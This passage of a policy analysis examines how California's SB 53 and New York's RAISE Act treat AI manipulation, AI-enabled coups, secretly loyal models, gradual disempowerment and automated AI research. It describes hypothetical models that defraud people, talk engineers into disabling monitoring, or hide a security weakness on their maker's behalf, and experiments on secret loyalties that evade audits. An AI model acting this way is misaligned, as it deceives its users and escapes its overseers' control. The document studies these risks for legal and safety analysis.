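A model that acts without human supervision to defraud people comes closest to meeting the definition. The listed crimes include extortion and theft by false pretense, which means obtaining someone's property by lying. A model that poses as a grandson in jail and asks for bail money would qualify, and so would one that threatens to publish someone's private photographs unless the victim pays. A companion chatbot that encourages lonely users to keep buying it gifts probably would not qualify if it made no threats and told no lies.

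The harm threshold and the single-incident condition then exclude most such campaigns. If each victim loses $2,000, more than 500,000 thefts would have to count as one incident to meet the threshold. Scams that a criminal gang closely directs fall outside the definition at any scale, even if the model makes the gang far more productive.

#### A campaign that swings an election

Suppose a political group uses AI to deceive voters in a close race, and its candidate wins as a result. A stolen election does not in itself count towards the harm threshold, and the model's behaviour is not on the list either. People probably directed the campaign, and even a fully autonomous swarm of AI agents would not qualify, because deceiving voters is not one of the four listed crimes. The winner might later adopt a policy that costs billions, but a court would be unlikely to find that those losses arose from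 the incident in which the model misled voters.

Even if the legislature added election manipulation to the list, a campaign could still use a highly persuasive model that neither law regulates, because the model could fall below the computing threshold. The small model that matched GPT-4o in the *Science* study used roughly 7.5 × 10^23 operations in its initial training, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. GPT-4o itself used about 3.8 × 10^25 by the study's estimate, which is also below the threshold.

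#### A model that slowly shifts opinion

Suppose a popular assistant leans slightly towards one side whenever its users ask about housing or immigration. This could happen without anyone planning it. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audits five language models for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations where users had asked only for information or advice. If millions of people slowly changed their opinions in this way, the change would not qualify as an incident, a listed behaviour or a harm under either law. Neither law would require the developer to look for the effect, and an employee who discovered it could not rely on SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk.

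The experiments give little indication of how large this effect would be. A single conversation loses most of its influence within months, but a person who consults the same assistant every day would encounter the same slant again before that influence faded. Friends, newspapers and rival assistants might counteract the slant. Measuring the overall effect would require long studies of ordinary use that compare users of assistants with different slants.

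#### Manipulation as a route to other harms

Manipulation can also lead to a harm that the definition covers. A model might talk an engineer into switching off its monitoring. This would evade its developer's control, and it would count if mass casualties followed in the same incident. A model that incites a deadly riot is a harder case. If a person told it to do so, no listed behaviour occurred. If it acted without supervision, a prosecutor could argue that a human who did the same would be guilty of murder or assault, but this would depend on how directly the model's words led to the violence.

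### Should the laws leave manipulation out?

The most serious legal objection to regulating manipulation is that the First Amendment protects most attempts to persuade, including many that are false or play on emotion. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honours and rejected the idea that false statements generally lack First Amendment protection. A ban on manipulative political messages would face a similar challenge, especially if officials had to decide which messages were manipulative.

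SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, however, so adding manipulation to its list would not ban any speech. Disclosure requirements are easier to defend than bans, but courts can still block them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Developers could object in the same way to explaining what they consider manipulative. A requirement to report test results on specific conduct, such as whether a model will impersonate a real person or give voters the wrong polling date, would be easier to defend.

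Another objection is that other laws already deal with the worst cases. Fraud and extortion are crimes, consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, and election law punishes some kinds of interference with voting. Regulators can also extend old rules to new technology. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that after robocalls imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire residents to skip the 2024 primary, the Federal Communications Commission responded by making AI-generated voice calls illegal. But these laws mostly punish the person who deceives, often after the damage is done, and do not require developers to test their models beforehand. Murder and theft were also crimes before SB 53, and the legislature listed them anyway, so overlap with existing law cannot be the whole reason it left out large-scale manipulation.

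A stronger objection is that manipulation is hard to separate from good argument. Chatbots persuade largely by supplying facts, which is sometimes plainly beneficial. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which conversations with an evidence-based chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. A test that measured only how far a model changes minds would flag this chatbot as dangerous. Counting manipulative techniques would avoid that problem, but Akbulut and colleagues found that the count does not reliably predict whether a model will change anyone's mind.

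Still, lawmakers can require an assessment without drawing a perfect boundary. The European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities when these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also covers harmful manipulation. A developer could report how often its model invents evidence, how often it appeals to fear or guilt, and how much people's decisions change. These measures would not show that a model is safe, but outsiders could use them to compare models and notice if one became much worse.

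Opponents can also argue that the measured effects are too small to belong in a law about catastrophes. The Wisconsin figures, the sharp decline in effects over several months, and the fact that experimenters usually pay people for their attention all support this argument. But a small shift can decide a close election, and campaigns can repeat a cheap conversation just before people vote. California's legislators also acted on limited evidence when they listed the other three dangers, although they had more reason to be cautious about those because they could kill thousands of people at once.

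Average effects also don't show who benefits. If both sides in an election use equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders, the company that supplies the chatbots could still influence the outcome by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

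## Do the laws cover concentration of power?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not count the loss of democratic government, or of competition between companies, as a harm. They cover an attempt to seize power only if it could also cause mass casualties or enormous property damage through one of the listed behaviours. Even then, a coup that a person closely directs is more likely to fall outside the definition than one that models carry out alone. Nobody has yet used AI to seize control of a state, so the evidence on this risk consists of arguments about how it could happen, experiments on models with hidden loyalties, and a 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

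### Why seizing power takes many people

A would-be dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, resign or warn others. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany, but civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

AI could weaken this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, and if the model obeys one person unconditionally, so does every copy. A general who wanted to fire on a crowd would not need willing soldiers if armed robots could replace them. The check could weaken long before machines replaced everyone. If software does most of the planning and paperwork, a plot needs fewer accomplices, and fewer people could leak it.

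Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup, including in an established democracy. They identify three developments that would make this easier:

- **Workforces loyal to one leader.** A head of state or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that obey the leader personally. This can happen openly, perhaps in the name of efficiency. The danger appears when the leader gives an illegal order and nobody in the chain of command is inclined to refuse it.
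- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI project has a model trained to serve the head's interests while it appears to work normally for everyone else. One example in the paper is a military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, planning or persuading. A company might gain such a lead by automating its own research, and its leaders could keep the best system for themselves.

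These developments can reinforce each other. For instance, someone with exclusive access to a powerful model has more opportunity to give it a secret loyalty before anyone else can inspect it.

The argument depends heavily on who else has capable AI. If courts, opposition parties and rival companies have similar systems, they can use them to detect and resist a plot. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI projects share their capabilities with several groups and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The argument also requires AI that can replace people in the roles that matter, including those that involve using force, which is much harder than helping people write code.

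### How power can concentrate lawfully

A company or politician can also gain enormous power without breaking the law. If businesses replaced much of their staff with AI, the money they now spend on wages would go to the companies that own the models and chips. Those companies could use it to lobby or to buy news outlets and rival firms. A dominant supplier could also decide which customers get its best model, and at what price. In these cases a specific person or organisation gains influence, whereas people in general could lose influence without anyone in particular gaining it.

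Government contracts can give power to both sides. An agency that relies on one company's model for intelligence analysis may find it hard to overrule that company. The government can threaten to cut off a supplier that refuses its terms, and can use the supplier's technology to watch or coerce citizens.

Lawful concentration of power is harder to identify than a coup because each step may be legal and even useful. Whether a company has too much power depends less on its market share than on whether customers can leave, regulators can inspect it and competitors can still catch up. None of these factors is in the definition of catastrophic risk, and a company that became more powerful than any government without hurting anyone would not meet the harm threshold.

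### What experiments reveal about secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The beneficiary could be a foreign state, an AI company executive or another powerful actor. A loyalty that a company states in its published instructions for a model is different, because customers and journalists can object to it.

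Researchers have already built simple versions of secretly loyal models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models that behaved as ordinary assistants until a user expressed extreme views that could benefit a particular politician. The models then encouraged that user to take harmful action. They did this in about 70% of the test conversations meant to provoke it and very rarely in others.

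Auditors who could only talk to the models mostly missed the loyalty. Their standard questioning techniques never revealed it when they did not know which politician the model favoured. Even when they knew, the best technique exposed it in 17% of attempts on one model, and most techniques did worse. Checks of the training data worked better. They picked out harmful examples even when these were a small share of the total, though less precisely as the share fell. An outside auditor who sees only the finished model is therefore at a serious disadvantage.

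These were small models by 2026 standards, and their loyalty was narrow. They did not look for opportunities to help the politician or make long-term plans. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the position paper, treats it as an open question whether current methods could produce a model that would do these things. It also describes a milder case from July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4, in ordinary use, consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, Musk's company, called this unintended. The case is weak evidence of a plot, but it shows that a widely used model can give its owner's opinions special weight without telling its users.

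### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The conflict over Claude was about open restrictions, not a secret loyalty. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

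According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

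Two courts then disagreed about the government's conduct. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a separate 2018 law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

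On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree.

Each side had reason to fear the other's power. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty such restrictions create for a military that depends on a supplier. An elected government has a stronger claim to direct an army than a private company. But if every supplier must accept any use that the government considers lawful, one more group of people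 can no longer refuse. The dispute does not show that either side was planning to seize power, and both acted openly enough for courts to review what they did.

### Three cases under the definition

#### A company head directs obedient models

Suppose the head of an AI company uses its models to hack government communications, plan the arrest of legislators and install a new president. Even a successful coup does not meet the harm threshold if nobody is badly hurt and little property is lost.

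Suppose that armed robots under the models' control kill 200 people on the night of the coup. The deaths meet the threshold, plausibly in a single incident, but the models must also engage in one of the listed kinds of conduct. The killings probably qualify as autonomous murder if the company head gives one general order and leaves the models to carry it out. They do not qualify if the head chooses the targets and supervises the attack, because the models then have meaningful human oversight. Even a closely supervised coup would fall within the definition if the plotter used the models' expert help to make a nerve agent, because the weapons clause applies however closely a person directs the work.

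The clause on evading control does not obviously cover this case, since these models do what the head of their developer tells them. But the "frontier developer" here is the company, not its chief executive. If the executive told the models to hide their work from the board and the security team, a lawyer could argue that the models evaded the company's control even though they obeyed its most senior officer. Neither statute specifies whose orders count as the developer's. The argument would be stronger if the board had forbidden the project, and very weak if the executive controlled the board.

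A developer that tests its models for autonomous hacking would still find some of the abilities that a coup requires. But the definition gives the developer no clear reason to check whether one executive could remove a model's safeguards or use the model without leaving a record. The developer also writes its own assessment, and in this case the danger comes from the head of the company.

#### A model is secretly loyal to its maker

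Suppose a developer trains a model to secretly protect the company's interests. An electricity operator uses the model to maintain its control software and tells it to remove every security weakness, but the model leaves one in place and conceals it. Later, on the developer's orders, the model uses the weakness to cause a blackout that destroys $2 billion of equipment.

The model evades its user's control but not its developer's. The case probably qualifies, but only because the definition covers evading the control of the "developer or user". The developer could argue that a model following its maker's instructions is under control. That argument would be hard to win, because it would make the words "or user" almost redundant.

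The laws would not cover a subtler use of the same loyalty. If the model slanted its advice to a minister so that the ministry bought more of the company's products, it might still evade its user's control, but it need not cause death, serious injury or large property loss. Being affected by the minister's decisions does not make citizens users of the model.

The rules on critical safety incidents protect users even less, because deception counts only if the model deceives its *developer*. Deceiving users on the developer's behalf does not count, even if it shows that a catastrophe has become much more likely. If a foreign state had implanted the loyalty without the developer's knowledge, the model might deceive both users and developer, and the developer might then have to report it.

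#### A government watches its citizens under colour of law

Suppose a federal agency buys records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, then uses a model to profile everyone who has criticised the president. Amodei wrote that the government can already buy such records without a warrant and that AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life. Fortune (2026) reported that he told CBS this kind of surveillance "actually isn't illegal". According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The two men may be describing different practices, because "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition and buying records differs from intercepting calls.

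The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", but this programme would not meet the definition even without that exclusion. It kills nobody and destroys no property, and the model obeys the officials who use it. The same programme run by a state police force, which the exclusion does not cover, would not meet the definition for the same reasons.

The exclusion matters when government use could also cause mass casualties. Suppose federal forces let a model select and attack targets without supervision, and 60 people die. The exclusion removes this risk from the definition if the operation is lawful, but not if officials are only acting under colour of law, which means using their official authority to do something the law forbids.

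A developer has to make this distinction in advance, often with only the government's own legal opinion and perhaps without access to classified plans. Courts may take years to decide whether that opinion was right. Meanwhile, a company that wants to keep a federal customer has a strong incentive to accept that a planned use is lawful, so the exclusion is likely to be wider in practice than on paper.

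According to AGORA's text of SB 53, a frontier developer's contract with a federal body also prevails wherever the law "strictly conflicts" with it. A contract that permits any lawful use would not create such a conflict, because SB 53 does not restrict how customers use a model. A contract that forbade the company to disclose anything about a classified model might create one. The law allows redactions for national security, so conflicts should be rare, but a contract could still override a duty that the redaction rules leave in place.

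### Would California protect someone who reported a secret loyalty?

Suppose an employee discovers that the chief executive had a model trained to have a secret loyalty. A safety tester may be a "covered employee" under SB 53, but the engineer who ran the training probably is not. A covered employee must also have one of two grounds for reporting the discovery.

One ground is a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A hidden loyalty in military robots could meet this test, but one that biases answers about tax policy in a politician's favour would not, even if it affected millions of conversations.

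The other ground, that the company has violated SB 53, may be more useful. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification, including by insiders. If the executive bypassed those safeguards, the company has probably failed to follow its own framework, and a covered employee can report that without predicting any deaths. But the employee's protection may depend on how the company wrote its framework, because the modification may count as authorised if the framework lets the chief executive approve such changes.

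SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. It does not cover an employee who goes to a journalist or to the customer whom the model is deceiving, even if that employee is otherwise covered. The company's anonymous internal channel may not be safe either. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer accused in it, but this rule doesn't keep the report from that officer's allies.

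An employee outside the covered group can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. A report of a plot to overthrow the government by force would qualify, because such a plot is a federal crime. Protection is less certain for a report of a secret loyalty alone, because the employee would have to connect the loyalty to fraud, deceptive business practices or some other offence, and might have to do so before anyone had used it.

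### Do other laws already limit this kind of power?

American law already limits power in many ways. The Constitution divides the government into branches and protects individual rights, antitrust law restrains monopolies, and corporate law gives boards authority over executives. Judge Lin's ruling shows that courts can apply such limits to an AI dispute within months. A critic could reasonably question whether a law about weapons and cyberattacks should also cover concentration of power.

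These limits have gaps. Most constitutional rights restrict the government, not private companies. Antitrust law punishes firms that win or keep a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals, but generally not firms that win one with a better product. Directors answer mainly to the company and its shareholders, and a founder who holds most of the votes can usually replace them. Two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in the appeals court argued that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from government use of AI on huge collections of personal data (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Above all, these laws generally do not require a developer to check a model for a secret loyalty before supplying it to an army or a ministry.

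The scenarios are also speculative. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that a secret loyalty can cause catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at once, one of which is that someone can train the model to be loyal. Banerjee also thinks defenders have structural advantages, though they still have work to do. Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports a similar view, since checks of the training data could detect the narrow loyalty it produced.

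But California's legislature covered models that evade control without waiting for a disaster, and its committee's examples of that danger all came from tests. Waiting may also be riskier here than with other harms. Legislators can write better rules after a failed cyberattack, but a successful coup may remove them from power. None of this establishes how likely a coup is, and it would not justify expensive precautions against every imaginable plot. It does favour cheap checks, such as recording who changed a model's training.

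The last objection is that regulation may itself concentrate power. Compliance costs can protect large companies from new competitors. SB 53 reduces that problem by placing its heaviest duties on the largest developers, and its findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Government power is a harder problem, because an official who could decide which loyalties a model may have could press developers to make their models loyal to the current government. The Anthropic dispute shows how much pressure officials can apply to a company that refuses. Officials would have much less room to demand such loyalty under a rule that covers only who can alter a model and who has checked it than under a rule about which values the model should have.

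Safety measures can also concentrate power. A developer that limits its strongest model to a few vetted users makes it harder for terrorists to misuse the model, but it also gives those users the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Opening the model to everyone would end that exclusive access but make misuse easier. Sharing powerful systems among several independent groups, as Davidson and colleagues propose, is a compromise that works only if those groups are willing to check one another.

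## Do the laws cover gradual disempowerment?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their work. This can happen without anyone seizing power or any model disobeying people. The case for taking it seriously consists of a theoretical argument, a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue, and a few attempts in 2026 to model or measure it.

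### The argument step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need their work, attention and consent. A king who lets his peasants starve has no harvest to tax, and a culture that ruins its followers loses the people who would pass it on.
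3. As AI takes over the work, the systems need people less. Strikes and refusals lose their force, and votes and purchases lose some of theirs.
4. Competition pushes each company and government to make the change, even if its leaders can see where it leads.
5. Changes in one system speed up changes in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and media, much as the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence politics and culture.
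6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to secure their own survival.

Competition matters most here, because without it people could stop handing work over to AI. Suppose one insurer keeps 500 people to handle claims and a rival does the same work with AI at a tenth of the cost. The first insurer must follow or lose its customers. A government that keeps AI out of its army faces a similar choice if its neighbours don't. In both examples, the AI does what its owner asked. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI may produce it more efficiently than people did.

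The last step is the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI is not enough to meet that test, since people depend on electricity without having lost control of their governments. The paper also points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous after losing their influence, so rising living standards would not show that they still had it.

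### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and profits the other 40%. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, and has no other revenue. It collects 24% of national income, and three-quarters of that comes from workers. If AI then reduces the wage share to 30%, revenue falls to 19.5% of national income, and workers supply less than half of it.

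*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this effect with a fuller equation that includes public spending and consumption taxes. In its baseline case, automation raises output and wages, but the government's deficit still worsens because labour's share of income falls and labour is taxed at a higher rate than capital. Workers can therefore become richer while the state relies less on their taxes.

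The government in the example can close the gap by raising taxes on AI companies. If it gets revenue back to 24% of national income and the wage share later falls to 10%, workers would pay only an eighth of that revenue. If it also replaces most of its soldiers with autonomous weapons, neither a tax strike nor a mutiny would threaten it much. Elections may continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

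*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays, compares such a state to a rentier state, which gets its income mainly from a natural resource instead of taxes on its citizens. Political scientists use the term "political resource curse" for the claim that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that mineral-rich economies typically have low labour shares of income, large gaps in wealth and poor records on democratic freedom.

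Not all oil states treat their people badly, though. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have used oil money to give their citizens subsidies and public jobs. But their citizens cannot vote the ruler out, and this combination of comfort and powerlessness is closer than mass poverty to what the disempowerment argument predicts.

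Oil also cannot be the whole explanation. *When capital buys intelligence* contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches ordinary people, with Norway, which spends its oil money on strong social services. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969. Equatorial Guinea's president took power in 1979, well before the country's large oil discoveries of the 1990s. In both countries, the money seems to have strengthened the existing kind of government. If AI revenue works the same way, countries that already have strong institutions when it arrives have a better chance of keeping them.

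The comparison may understate the danger, because even an oil state needs people to staff its army, police and ministries. It may also overstate the danger, because an oil state can sell its product abroad, while AI companies sell much of theirs to businesses and consumers at home, who would keep some influence as long as they had money to spend.

### Would ownership, votes and obedient AI protect people?

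Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument are about misaligned AI or concentration of power. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he accepts that people might stop earning wages, but he argues that some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned nothing themselves, all income would go to human owners. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI does what people intend but everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

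This is a strong reply to the claim that *all* humans lose influence, but it doesn't apply to people who own no capital. Davidson agrees that they could lose influence through ordinary market forces, without anyone plotting against them. Capital owners are also less secure than they seem, because their property rights depend on a state that enforces them. A person who loses their savings today can at least go back to work, which might not be possible if AI has replaced human labor.

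Economic models differ on how well human ownership would hold up. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy with a human part and an AI-run part, each accumulating capital. Even if the AI systems respect human property, the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. But this result assumes that AI systems accumulate capital of their own, and Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let them, since an owner can use AI to make money and keep all of it. Whether the law allows AI systems to own property may therefore matter a great deal.

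Governments could also tax the proceeds and share them out. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), revenue from a levy on AI keeps rising with the tax rate, even after companies respond by supplying less AI, but output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. The tax seems feasible, but people who live on it would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how it spends them. British kings did not lose their power quietly, however. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James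 II fled the country in 1688. This history supports the claim that a title can become empty, but not that it can happen without anyone noticing.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly argues that gradual scenarios in general include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the movements, conflicts and changes of mind that new technologies usually provoke. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause major disruption, perhaps before the AI arrives. Leaving out such reactions is a serious gap in the argument, because in step 4 companies and governments can respond only to competition. Still, resistance works best while people have something to withhold. A strike by nurses matters less to a hospital that can run without them, so resistance might succeed early on but fail once people's work is no longer needed.

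Davidson's view that AI would protect people also depends on whose instructions the AI follows. A model that serves a tax ministry will pursue the ministry's goals, which may differ from the taxpayers'. He suggests many problems of political oversight would become manageable if everyone had an AI that represented their own political interests. This would require companies to build such assistants honestly and people to prefer them to assistants that flatter. He also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good if it governs better than selfish or incompetent humans. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake will disagree, and measuring how well AI governs cannot settle that disagreement.

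### Is the claim too vague to test?

Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out. Their account is consistent with almost any increase in AI use, and with prosperity. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also questions whether present institutions are as responsive to people as the argument assumes. If they aren't, people never had some of the influence they are supposed to lose.

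Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to track gradual disempowerment, including AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, cultural production and lawmaking. These measures would be useful but ambiguous. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that a programmer who has AI write all their code may have gained power rather than lost it, and recommends adding evidence such as interviews with the people concerned. It would be better to examine what happens when people and AI disagree. If officials regularly overrule an AI system and their decisions stand, that is evidence against disempowerment, however often they use the system.

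Several researchers tried in 2026 to make the idea more precise. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, uses the mathematics of collective choice to study "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. On a board of five people that decides by majority, the smallest decisive coalitions have three members, and there are ten of them. If an AI system replaces one member, only four of the ten consist entirely of people. If AI systems replace three members, none do, and the three systems can decide everything alone.

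The same model covers a subtler case, in which all five members are human but AI chooses the options that reach them. At the end of the process, one smallest coalition decides every question. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how many decisive coalitions there are, how small they can be and who belongs to them. An observer could determine these things, at least in bodies with clear voting rules, but would find it harder in a ministry where an official signs whatever the software recommends.

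*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) works on the scale of one person who relies on an AI adviser. Its index is the value that the person could have achieved with no adviser, minus the value they can expect after relying on one, both judged by their original goals:

Disempowerment = value without the adviser − expected value with the adviser

A helpful adviser lowers the index, so reliance alone does not count as a loss. The model leaves out some of the more worrying cases, those in which the adviser changes the person's goals.

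Disempowerment could also reinforce itself. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) describes a loop in which people delegate to AI because it is more efficient, lose the skills they no longer use, and become less able to resist further delegation. How soon this would matter depends on how quickly people lose those skills. If they lost 8% of their remaining capacity each year, half of the original would be gone in a little over eight years, but at 2% a year it would take about 34. Forecasts of when the loss becomes irreversible will therefore be of little use until someone measures the rate.

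The economic evidence for decline is mixed. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, labour's share of income falls while AI spreads, then recovers to between about 40% and 67% in the mature economy, depending on how many new tasks emerge for people. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that the labour share in all 12 industrialised countries it studied is higher than the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered the share could raise pay. The political danger would remain if workers owned little of the capital.

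Observations of real use are narrower still. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations in which a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It connects these cases to the larger argument through competition. If teams of people and AI outperform people alone while expressing the users' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on more than 20 companies, where workers had moved towards supervising automated systems but skill requirements had not changed in any consistent direction. This evidence shows that the early steps of the argument can be studied, but it does not show that society as a whole has lost influence.

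### Why the definition does not fit

The state that lives on AI revenue falls outside the laws' definition of catastrophic risk for several independent reasons. A citizen whose government no longer listens has not suffered an injury or lost any property, so the harm is the wrong kind. Lost wages don't obviously count either, since a job that a worker might have kept is not normally property. The harm also comes from thousands of hiring decisions, contracts and budgets over many years, rather than from a single incident. Finally, the models engage in none of the listed behaviours, since they don't help with weapons or commit crimes, and they do what their developers and users want.

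The requirement that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm is harder to judge. If 20 developers supply the models and rivals would quickly replace any one of them, each can plausibly deny that its model made a material difference. That denial would be less plausible from a company that supplied half the market. But even a material contribution would not bring the process under the definition, because the other conditions would still not be met.

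Gradual disempowerment could cause many deaths and still fall outside the definition. Suppose the government stops funding hospitals for people who no longer pay tax, and 5,000 of them die over ten years. That is a hundred times the casualty threshold, but the deaths do not arise from one incident, and no model has done anything on the list. If the federal government made the cuts lawfully, the exclusion for lawful federal activity would probably apply too. Adding "replacing human workers" to the list would not bring these deaths under the definition unless the legislature also removed the single-incident condition.

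### Could developers' reports reveal the process?

SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy of the statute, describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. That method cannot detect a process that produces no incidents. The transparency reports have a related weakness, because each covers a new or substantially modified model when it is released. Suppose ten developers each release two models a year, and each release lets employers automate another 0.1% of today's paid work. No single report would look alarming, but together the releases would automate 2% of that work each year, or a fifth of it in ten years.

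A different disclosure rule could reveal part of this. Developers can see roughly which industries and public bodies use their models and, in some products, how often a person approves or changes the result. If every large developer reported these figures in the same form each year, a state office could add them up and track the trend. The laws do not currently require such reports, and the anonymised yearly summaries of critical safety incidents would not include these figures.

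Even good usage figures would omit the most important facts. A developer may know that a welfare agency sends its model a million cases a month, but not whether the agency has dismissed its caseworkers, whether claimants can appeal to a person, or whether anyone remembers how to do the work without the model. The agency knows these things, and national statistics offices already measure wages and tax receipts. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations and governments to track who takes part in their decisions and to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. Those duties would fall mainly on AI users, whom SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not regulate.

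Davidson argues that society can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, fears instead that people will neglect the loss of human agency for the next five years, when the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes may arise. Collecting figures now would be useful on either view, because people can't recognise a slow decline later without a record of where it began.

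## Why is AI that automates AI research treated as a risk?

Automated AI research could improve models faster than companies and governments can check them. It doesn't injure anyone or destroy anything by itself, but it could make other dangers, including some that SB 53 and the RAISE Act list, arrive sooner and be harder to control. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the routine work at the leading companies, but the best available estimate was that it had not yet set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

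### Assistance, autonomous research and self-improvement

An AI system assists research when a person decides what to do and the system helps with a step, such as writing the code for an experiment. It does research autonomously when a person gives it a goal and it works out the experiments itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an autonomous project from April 2026, in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

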